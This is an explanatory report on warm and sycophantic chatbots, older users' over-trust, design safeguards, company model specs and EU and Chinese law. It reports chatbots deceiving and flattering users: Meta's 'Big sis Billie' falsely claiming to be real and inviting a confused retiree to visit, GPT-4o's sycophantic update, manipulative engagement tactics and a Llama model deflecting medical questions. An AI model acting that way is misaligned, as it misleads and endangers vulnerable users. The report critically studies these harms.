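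Reverse causation alone can produce a large difference in unhappiness between people who use chatbots for companionship and those who don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are unhappy and chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood. If 30% of the unhappy users and 7.5% of the others seek companionship, each group will supply 60 companionship users. Half of the companionship users will then be unhappy, compared with 16% of the remaining users.

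It could also explain the result for disclosure, since people with serious troubles have more to disclose. Alternatively, something else could cause both the low well-being and the chatbot use. A widow, for example, may be unhappy and have more free evenings. Likewise, intensive users may be happier because people in good spirits enjoy inventing stories with a chatbot, even if the use does not make them happier.

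The study gives some support to the idea that people turn to chatbots when they lack company. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that companionship was their main purpose, and they disclosed more. But the link was weak, since social network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used Character.AI mainly for companionship. Age by itself had no detectable relationship with this purpose.

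Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using chatbots for company weakened the link between having few friends and low well-being. If chatbots were a good substitute for friends, one might expect people with few friends who used chatbots for company to fare better than similar people who did not. This finding counts a little against the most optimistic claims for companion chatbots, and is compatible with the randomised trials, which found no clear effect of a friendly manner on loneliness or well-being within a month.

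### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef who lived with his wife, Linda, in Piscataway, New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed his last days for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using his family's account and the transcript of his chats. After a stroke in 2017, Wongbandue could no longer concentrate well enough to cook. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

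Wongbandue began talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. Meta had developed an earlier version with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The persona introduced itself as the user's "older sister and confidante". Wongbandue's first message was the letter T, apparently a typing error. According to his daughter, Julie, every message he received after that was "incredibly flirty" and ended with heart emojis.

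Wongbandue told the chatbot that he liked it, that he had had a stroke and that he was confused. He never asked for a romance. When the chatbot said it had feelings beyond "sisterly love", he suggested that they meet first, and it proposed a visit. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

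On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city, but he brushed off her questions about who he was visiting. Julie phoned and tried to talk him out of going. Linda took him on an errand to distract him and later hid his phone. The family called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 that evening he set off for the station at a jog. About half an hour later he fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. His family discovered the chatbot only the next day, when they looked through his phone. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

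Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people and start romantic conversations. It said the persona was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

Reuters had also seen Meta's 200-plus pages of internal rules for its chatbots. The rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing meetings, and they did not require information to be accurate. They allowed a chatbot to tell someone, for example, that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children, but at the time of the report it had not changed the rules on romance with adults or on false information.

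Wongbandue doubted the chatbot and asked it several times to confirm its claims, but he consulted no other source. The word "AI" appeared in small type beneath its name, and a warning that an AI had generated the messages stood at the top of the chat until the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to indicate that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the name. A healthy person might have noticed that 123 Main Street was an unlikely address. Wongbandue apparently trusted the chatbot's repeated assurances more than the label.

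Julie thought the chatbot was "giving him what he wants to hear", which would be sycophancy. But that explains only part of what happened, because the chatbot introduced the romance and suggested meeting in person. She considered its lie about being real the decisive failure, which seems right. A persona could have been just as affectionate without claiming to be real or to have an apartment, so the case is much stronger evidence against deception than against warmth.

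Wongbandue also had a family who loved him and argued with him all day, but they could not protect him from the chatbot's falsehoods, partly because they did not know that a chatbot was involved. Linda suspected that a person was luring him to the city to rob him.

### An update that users liked

A month after Wongbandue's death, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, fully released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

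OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those positive results and later called that decision "the wrong call".

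The episode supports the first step in the critics' argument, that companies make assistants agreeable because users like them that way. It also fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that people rate harmful agreement highly. But OpenAI's account of the causes was its own early assessment, and it did not cover how the update affected what users believed or did. The episode is therefore evidence that the model was sycophantic rather than that it harmed particular people.

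### What is documented and what is alleged

Many of the best-known cases come from lawsuits, in which one side presents its own version of events. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a claim by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and became his suicide coach. In an earlier lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old, a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the family's account is correct and considers whether the claims would then be valid, so the ruling did not establish that they were true.

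Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Character.AI has since settled and that the state of Florida has sued OpenAI. A settlement ends a case without a trial, so the facts remain undecided. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid publicity or legal costs.

The table separates what the evidence establishes from what remains uncertain.

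| Case | Documented | Alleged or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wongbandue | The chat transcript, his journey and fall, Meta's written rules | That he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had admitted to being a machine |
| GPT-4o update | The model's sycophancy and its withdrawal, by OpenAI's own admission | Which changes caused the sycophancy, and whether it harmed anyone |
| Adam Raine | His death and his parents' lawsuit | That ChatGPT isolated him and coached him towards suicide |
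| The Florida pastor with a blood clot | His lawsuit | That ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and supported his decision to stay at home |

The transcript makes the Wongbandue case unusually strong evidence, because readers can see what the chatbot wrote and what he did as a result. Chat records may eventually settle some of the allegations in the lawsuits too. But even a fully documented case cannot show how often such things happen, because families and journalists publicise the worst outcomes, while cases in which someone doubted a chatbot's claim to be real and came to no harm go unreported.

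### Fraud and keeping people talking

The harms described so far were mostly unintended, but criminals can also use friendly chatbots to deceive people. Think Global Health describes schemes in which a chatbot poses as a human to older people looking for company on Facebook or a dating app. The FBI has warned of a record rise in cyberattacks against older adults. Peter Slattery, who leads an MIT project that tracks more than 700 harmful events linked to AI, says malicious use accounts for the largest share of reported incidents.

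These are signs of a serious problem, but they do not measure how much chatbots add to it. Cyberattacks could have increased for other reasons, and a database of reported incidents includes only what people notice and report. Think Global Health cites an estimate that 82% of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing information or opening harmful links, use AI to get past security software. The estimate does not show whether AI makes people more likely to believe these emails.

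An experiment by Harvard University and Reuters showed that AI chatbots can help write successful phishing emails aimed at older people. However, an email gives its recipient little time to become attached to the sender. To measure the effect of a friendly conversation, researchers would have to compare how many people comply with a harmless request from a friendly chatbot, a plain one and, preferably, a human fraudster. Comparing older and younger participants would then show whether age made a difference.

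Companies can also use friendliness to keep people talking. Moore and colleagues cite research finding that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when people try to end a conversation. In their own study, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side had expressed romantic interest. Romance may not have been the cause, because people who declare their love to a chatbot may already have planned to talk for longer.

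Horwitz provides some evidence of intent. Current and former Meta employees said that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. Two people told him that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had complained in meetings that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tested several of Meta's personas and found that they still flirted unless the reporter firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real. These chats show that Wongbandue's experience was not a single malfunction, but they cannot establish how often other users had similar experiences.

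People can also stay attached after they recognise the deception. Marti DeLiema, who studies fraud and elder abuse at the University of Minnesota, told Think Global Health that it is nearly impossible to persuade victims to break off a relationship with a scammer. One romance scam victim knew that the chatbot did not love them, but said that it messaged them every morning, while their own children did not call even once a month. Reminding this victim that the chatbot was a machine would probably have changed little.

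## Design safeguards and how far they have been tested

Researchers and companies have proposed safeguards that remind people they are talking to a machine, change what an assistant says or how it says it, prompt people to check its answers, or try to stop regular use from becoming dependence. Developers have mostly tested the content of replies, which they can do without recruiting participants. They know much less about how safeguards affect users, especially older people.

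### Testing for sycophancy before release

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. In a later statement quoted in Willison (2025), it said that problems with a model's personality should be "launch blocking", meaning they should stop a release. To test for sycophancy, a company can collect conversations in which a user is mistaken or wants approval for something unwise, have the new model reply, and get people or another model to grade the replies. If too many fail, it delays the release. Choosing the conversations and deciding how many failures to allow are harder than running the test.

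Measured rates of sycophancy can vary widely with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and, according to a passage Willison quotes, 38% of those about spirituality. A company that looked only at the overall rate could miss the subjects on which its model is most sycophantic.

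Anthropic then identified the situations in which Claude tended to give in and wrote training conversations based on them. After this training, Opus 4.7 improved on other subjects as well as relationships. However, Anthropic designed the test, trained the model on similar situations and judged the results. Outsiders using their own test conversations might find a smaller improvement. Flattery is also hard to identify in a conversation about someone's faith, so the 38% is probably less certain than the other figures.

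OpenAI also tests for "emotional reliance", which, according to Search Engine Journal, it defines as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In October 2025 it changed its default model to recognise such attachment and encourage people to contact friends, relatives or professionals. OpenAI reported that 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards, based on its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. These percentages are relative, so they don't show how many replies still fall short. A fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 15 and a fall from 10 to 3 are both 70% reductions.

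Testing an assistant's replies also can't show whether people become dependent on it. ChatGPT might respond perfectly whenever a widower mentions his loneliness, and he might still stop ringing his sister because ChatGPT is available at three in the morning. Only studies that follow people over time can detect this. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI promised more social science research and more tests of how its models affect people emotionally.

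### Written rules for GPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* mainly for Claude to read. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

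The table compares what the companies ask of their models on the points that matter most for over-trust.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Approach questions objectively, and don't take a side merely because the user might want to hear it | Be tactful but honest, and don't give vague answers to placate people |
| Dependence | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Don't encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest |
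| Users' own decisions | Raise things the user may have overlooked, but leave the decision to them | Look out for people without being paternalistic |

The two documents give similar guidance on flattery. The Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios that telling people something hard to hear, without being harsh, can be a way of caring for them (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). Both models should therefore tell the woman on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, even if she is sure it is safe.

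OpenAI says that if someone wants to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made. The previous version of its guidance, the *Model Spec* (2025), compared the assistant to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and asks Claude to care whether someone who comes to it for emotional support has other support too. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly discouraged language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

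Neither approach makes it easy to decide what to do about the widower who asks a chatbot about every letter he receives. If GPT explains a letter and leaves him to decide, it respects his agency but may not give him the help he wants. Claude would have to judge whether he would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. He might well, because the letters confuse him and the chatbot explains them patiently. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases like this.

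The new Model Spec also leaves more of the tone to users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since retired most of its detailed style guidance so that the style can adapt to what people prefer. Users who like an effusive assistant can therefore have one, but GPT should not start agreeing with them as well. Mowshowitz regrets the removal of passages about kindness and loving humanity, which he considers more than matters of style.

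OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic says something similar in its constitution. A 25% rate of sycophancy about relationships is one measure of the gap between intended and actual behavior. The documents are useful mainly because outsiders can hold the companies to them.

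### Changing the tone without changing the facts

Mathur and colleagues treat an assistant's personality and the evidence it cites as separate layers of design. A warmth setting could change the greetings, sympathy and choice of words without changing the facts or warnings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025) that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test independently.

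Experiments on models partly support the idea that warmth and sycophancy can be separated. The right instruction made GPT-6 Astra much less sycophantic without making it colder. But when Ogasawara and colleagues weakened sycophancy inside an older model, they also reduced its warmth, so developers can't assume that the two will stay separate. They could check by asking a model the same medical questions at every warmth setting and comparing the facts in its replies.

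Evidence from the home is probably most useful in emergencies, where it raised Robin's ratings most. Mathur also interviewed 23 older adults who lived alone and used voice assistants. According to Georgia Tech, they wanted more conversation in casual settings but direct, factual statements when their safety was at stake. An assistant might therefore say that the stove has been on for 40 minutes and nobody has been in the kitchen for 30.

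People can check this kind of evidence for themselves, which is a better reason to include it than the fact that it raises trust. But it requires sensors that record when people enter their own kitchens. Explanations can also make people overconfident. Mathur and colleagues cite a study in which people relied too much on an AI system that explained itself in conversation, because they thought they understood it better than they did.

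Short experiments may not show which tone older people want at home. In another study that Mathur and colleagues cite, the personalities older adults preferred in brief laboratory sessions differed from those they preferred over longer use at home. Letting people change the tone later therefore seems safer than making their first-day choice permanent.

### How to express doubt

An assistant can also say when it is unsure. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They seem to have accepted fewer wrong answers from the engine, but still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect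 that could have been due to chance.

Stating an assistant's confidence as a percentage may work less well with older people. Mathur's interviewees had an overwhelmingly negative reaction to confidence scores. If an assistant said it was 92% confident, they wanted to know what the figure was based on. Mathur told Georgia Tech that younger people tend to like such numbers and rely on them too much, whereas the numbers make older people trust the assistant less. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because if the assistant really is right 92% of the time, a person who rejects its advice because of the number may lose good help. Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question whether older users need different aids to calibrate their trust.

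Expressions of doubt help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An answer given with doubt then has a 31% chance of being wrong, compared with about 3% for one given without. If a cautious company makes the assistant express doubt about every answer, the user only knows that each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and she may start to ignore the expressions of doubt.

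A specific reason for doubt is more useful than a general one. If an assistant says "I don't know what other medicines you take", the user learns what information is missing and what to ask the pharmacist. A warning such as "I may make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the user decide what to do next.

### A warm reply that disagrees

Suppose the woman on warfarin writes that her back is terrible this morning and that ibuprofen must be safe because the shop sells it without a prescription. A warm but sycophantic assistant might reply, "You poor thing! You're quite right, it's a very common medicine, so take some and have a good rest." A better reply would be:

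> I'm sorry your back is so bad this morning. Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin. Together they can cause serious bleeding, even though you can buy ibuprofen without a prescription. Your pharmacist can suggest something safer. Paracetamol is often a better choice, but regular doses can also affect warfarin, so ask how much you can take. Have you already taken any ibuprofen today? If you have, ring the pharmacist or your doctor now. If you have black stools, vomit blood or get a sudden severe headache, call an ambulance.

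The reply is sympathetic about her pain but doesn't praise her reasoning. The instruction comes in the second sentence, where a tired person is likely to hear it, and the third explains why her assumption was wrong. She can confirm the advice with someone who has her prescription records. The reply doesn't express doubt about the drug interaction, which is well established. But it asks whether she has already taken a tablet, because the assistant has no information about that.

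A colder version could leave out the first sentence and keep every fact, but she might be less inclined to ask next time. The reply is rather long for a voice assistant, which could give the warning first, ask whether she has taken any, and leave the question of paracetamol to the pharmacist.

### Making people stop and check

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several interruptions in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

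The interruptions also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't. This is a concern for anyone who is ill, exhausted or forgetful, because a pause helps only if the person uses it to think. The experiment was not designed to study older people, so it can't show whether such delays would protect or merely irritate them.

Links to sources may help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the AI gave sources. But a source can reassure people who never open it. The University of Maryland lists the "mere presence" of citations among the features that lead people to trust a chatbot.

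A link is also little use to someone who uses a voice assistant or can't read small print. An offer to ring the pharmacy might serve the same purpose better. *The Decision to Verify* suggests that many people wouldn't follow a link anyway.

The researchers at Maryland suggest that a chatbot could deliberately drop its charming tone, or even manipulate its answers, to make people verify them, but they did not test these ideas. A change of tone before a warning seems reasonable, but deliberately false answers would be dangerous for someone asking about her medication and would give her good reason to stop trusting the assistant.

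Too many interruptions could make people careless. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions might train them to confirm everything automatically. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If it asks the user to check every answer, she must make 25 checks for each error she finds. If it asks only about medicines, money and emergencies, it might prompt her 10 times and cover 3 of the errors. She would then make about 3 checks for each error, though she would miss one error. Most people would tolerate the second system for longer.

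KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an AI agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The check would stop the agent when a fraudster might have sent a false invoice, without bothering the user about the electricity bill every month.

### Preventing dependence

Break reminders are the simplest safeguard against dependence. After an hour of conversation, for example, an app might suggest a break. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made people only slightly less lonely, so a message that the user can dismiss would probably help less. A pause might matter more, though, to someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot.

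Limits on memory are harder to judge. Axios warns that tailoring tone and memory to individuals can create false intimacy or reinforce what they already believe. But an assistant that forgets a woman takes warfarin can't warn her about ibuprofen. It would be better to limit how the assistant uses its memories than to make it forget everything. KIberblick reports that, under the new Model Spec, GPT should not mention something merely because it remembers it, or treat a single request as a permanent preference. It should also distinguish what users told it from what it inferred and, if they ask, explain how it used this information.

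Rules that limit memory might make an assistant less intrusive, but there is little evidence that they would prevent overreliance. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personal information made no clear difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted.

There is better evidence for limiting a chatbot's persona. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues liked the most relationship-seeking model less than a moderate one, so companies could avoid the extremes without losing much of what people enjoy. Companies could also stop chatbots from claiming human feelings or inviting people to visit, as "Big sis Billie" did with Thongbue Wongbandue, since a chatbot can be pleasant company without doing either.

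Referring users to other people is hard to do well. Suggesting that a user ring a friend is good advice if she has drifted away from her friends, but may be painful if they have died. A referral can also replace an answer the user needs, as when a Llama model sent upset people to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions. The assistant should give the safety information first, then suggest a particular person or service. OpenAI's figures measure how much more often ChatGPT's replies met the company's standards after its 2025 update, but not how many people followed the advice or felt less alone.

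### Should a carer be involved?

A relative or carer can notice things that an assistant cannot, for example that a man planning to visit a friend in New York no longer knows anyone there. Wongbandue's family tried to stop him from going but did not know that the friend was a chatbot. An assistant could let users name a trusted person in advance and choose which events would trigger a message to that person, such as a large payment, a plan to meet a stranger, or repeated confusion about medicines.

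Alerting a relative or carer reduces the user's privacy. An older woman may ask an assistant about incontinence or a new boyfriend because she doesn't want her son to know. If she thinks it might report to him, she may stop asking it questions, including ones about her medication. Some carers are also controlling or dishonest, and an alert about money could help a relative who is stealing from her.

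Under the Model Spec's rule on "contextual integrity", information suitable for a private reply may be out of place in a message to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant, so a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. By the same reasoning, an alert to a user's son should contain only what he needs to know, such as "Your mother may have taken two medicines that are unsafe together", rather than the whole conversation.

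Sharing should therefore be optional, limited to subjects the user has chosen, and easy to turn off. This is harder with dementia, because a person may agree to alerts while she can understand them and object later, when she no longer remembers why she agreed. Her family would then have to weigh her earlier wishes against her present ones, so it would help to agree in advance on what should happen.

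Mathur's interviews suggest that designers of assistants for older people have sometimes favoured carers' needs, such as keeping track of daily tasks, and left some older people feeling like a box to be checked. This is another reason to be careful, because an older person may not want a system that reassures their family.

### Reminding people that it isn't human

A user who asks whether a chatbot is human should always get a truthful answer. Wongbandue did not get one. It is less clear whether a chatbot should keep reminding users that it isn't human when they haven't asked.

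A clear label saying that the assistant is an AI is easy to add and may help someone who is confused or has forgotten what they are talking to. The label needs to stay on the screen, because the warning in Wongbandue's chat disappeared once a few messages had arrived. A voice assistant has no screen, so it would have to say aloud that it is an AI, perhaps at the start of a conversation and whenever the person seems unsure.

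Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little for people who already know this, such as the romance scam victim who valued a chatbot's daily messages. Warning labels also failed to reduce the influence of sycophancy, but this is only indirect evidence because those labels concerned flattery rather than whether the chatbot was human.

Reminders that a chatbot is a machine could also hurt isolated people. Suppose a widow tells a companion chatbot that nobody has phoned her since Sunday, and a notice appears saying that she is talking to a machine that cannot care about her. The notice is accurate, but it appears when she is most likely to take it as proof that she is alone. It helps if she closes the app and rings a neighbour, but if she has nobody to ring, it may take away a small comfort without replacing it. She may have turned to the chatbot after her human company was gone,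 so it is not safe to assume that she would return to it.

This argument is plausible, but it does not show that reminders usually do harm. A fair test would randomly assign isolated people to get reminders on a fixed schedule, only when they seem confused, or only when they ask. It would measure their distress, their contact with other people, and whether they knew the chatbot was artificial. Without the first two measures, researchers could mistake a reminder that people understand for one that helps them.

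A reminder that a chatbot is not human seems most useful when someone is about to act on the belief that it is, for example by sending it money or packing a suitcase to visit it. It seems least useful in the middle of a conversation about grief with someone who has never mistaken the chatbot for a person.

### Is all this patronising?

Some people may object that these safeguards treat older people like children. A retired pharmacist, for example, may reasonably feel insulted if asked to confirm that she has understood a warning about ibuprofen. Many of Mathur's interviewees already felt excluded from the design of the assistants they used. "A lot of products are being made for them but not with them," Mathur told Georgia Tech.

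Age is a poor way to decide who needs protection. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are over 65, and 10% of them are vulnerable, compared with 4% of the 800 younger users. Extra checks for everyone over 65 would cover 20 vulnerable people but burden 180 who don't need them. They would also miss 32 vulnerable younger people, more than half of all the vulnerable users. The percentages are invented, but an age rule would have this problem whenever vulnerability is uncommon and younger users are numerous.

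Basing checks on what a person is about to do would be fairer than basing them on age. Anyone who asks about mixing warfarin and ibuprofen should get the same clear warning, whether they are 35 or 85. An assistant can offer everyone larger text, slower speech or help from a relative, and let them choose. It can also respond to signs of confusion in the conversation, though it will sometimes mistake a joke or a typing error for confusion.

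People may stop using a cold assistant, as the ratings of the disagreeable Robin suggest, and they would then lose its fire alerts and medicine reminders. This is a good reason to make an assistant warm, but not to make it agree with users. An assistant can sympathize with the woman with the sore back and correct her in the same reply, and the experiments on current models suggest that developers can get much closer to this than they have so far.

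Respecting people also means letting them ignore advice. If a user understands the risk of bleeding and still wants to take ibuprofen, the assistant should not pretend it is safe or keep lecturing her. It can repeat the warning once, urge her to speak to the pharmacist first, and make sure she knows the signs of bleeding. Leaving the choice to her is harder to accept if she is confused, and an assistant often can't tell from a few sentences whether someone is confused or merely stubborn.

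## Laws that govern how assistants and companions may treat vulnerable people

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these safeguards. The European Union bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerable people, China requires companion services to watch for dependence in users, and some American states require companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. But these laws mainly target manipulation, dependence and suicide, and offer little protection when a well-meant assistant gives a wrong answer.

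### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

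The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain these terms most fully. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the bans because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

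Exploitation means making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. The Commission's examples of vulnerable people include older people with reduced cognitive capacity, even without dementia, and people with long-term mental or intellectual impairments. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. A company that took advantage only of a mentally sharp 81-year-old's loneliness might not break this rule.

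Material distortion is a substantial effect on what someone does, even if the company did not intend it. Article 5(1)(a), a separate ban on manipulation and deception, also requires that the person became appreciably less able to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) omits this requirement because the people it protects already find such decisions harder.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act doesn't define "significant", but the Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would usually be too minor, but a serious loss of savings could qualify. An authority must also show a plausible causal link between the exploitation and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm.

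### A mistaken answer and a sales pitch

The assistant that told the woman on warfarin to take ibuprofen would probably not break Article 5(1)(b). Its answer changed what she did and could have caused serious bleeding, but the assistant did not exploit her age and might have told a 40-year-old the same thing. The Commission similarly reasons that an app disabled people cannot use does not exploit their disability, because the app does not target it.

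Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply either. The European Commission says a system that incidentally gives false information may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. But this exception is weaker when the provider intends the system for sensitive uses such as health, so a company that sold the assistant to older people as a medical adviser would find it harder to rely on the exception.

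The guidelines do not settle whether severe sycophancy is a form of manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting the human feedback used in training. OpenAI thinks that training on users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, so an authority could argue that severe sycophancy qualifies. The company could argue in its defence that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken proper precautions.

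Suppose a companion chatbot works out that a widower is lonely and says it will pine for him unless he buys it expensive virtual gifts. If it also exploits his failing memory, Article 5(1)(b) could apply. If it exploits only his loneliness, Article 5(1)(a) could still apply, since one of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that exploits emotional dependency in advertisements to push people into very harmful purchases. In either case, the amount matters because spending his savings would be significant harm, while buying a €10 gift hardly would be.

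Making an AI assistant warm is still legal. The European Commission considers a companion that seems human in order to be more engaging to be outside the ban if it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Consumer law may be more useful for smaller losses, because the EU's rules against misleading and aggressive sales practices do not require significant harm.

### Enforcement in Europe

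National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to them. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office gained powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). New transparency rules took effect the same day, requiring providers to design chatbots so that people know they are not dealing with a human. The EU added further bans on 2 December, but the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes these as covering non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, not companions. No authority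 appears to have announced a penalty under Article 5(1)(b).

### China's rules on dependence

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its internet regulator and four other agencies issued rules on "human-like interaction services" on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains the full text in Japanese.

The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-answering tools and work assistants that do not involve such interaction. The woman's kitchen assistant would therefore probably be exempt when it answers a question about her tablets, even if the answer is wrong.

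Companion services must not cater to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. This is unusually close to a legal ban on sycophancy, although flattery alone does not seem to violate the rule. Services also must not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them, or aim to replace human contact.

The government encourages using the technology to provide companionship for older people. Providers that serve older people must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Providers must also complete a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers their protections for older users.

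The December 2025 draft, published as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), was stricter in some ways. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts | Required at registration for minors and older users | Providers must ask all users for necessary details, such as age and a guardian or emergency contact |
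| When to alert the contact | Explicit suicidal or similar crises; for older users, any danger to life, health or property | Threats to any user's life or health, or major financial loss |
| Imitating relatives | Banned for older users | No ban for older users; providers may not offer minors virtual relatives |
| Suicidal users | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene, for example by offering help |
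| Dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence, and must show a notice when they find signs of it |
| Reminders that it is AI | Pop-ups at first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | A general duty to inform users, with prominent notices such as pop-ups on signs of dependence |
| Two hours of continuous use | A pop-up suggesting a pause | A message about time spent, repeated every two hours |
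| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

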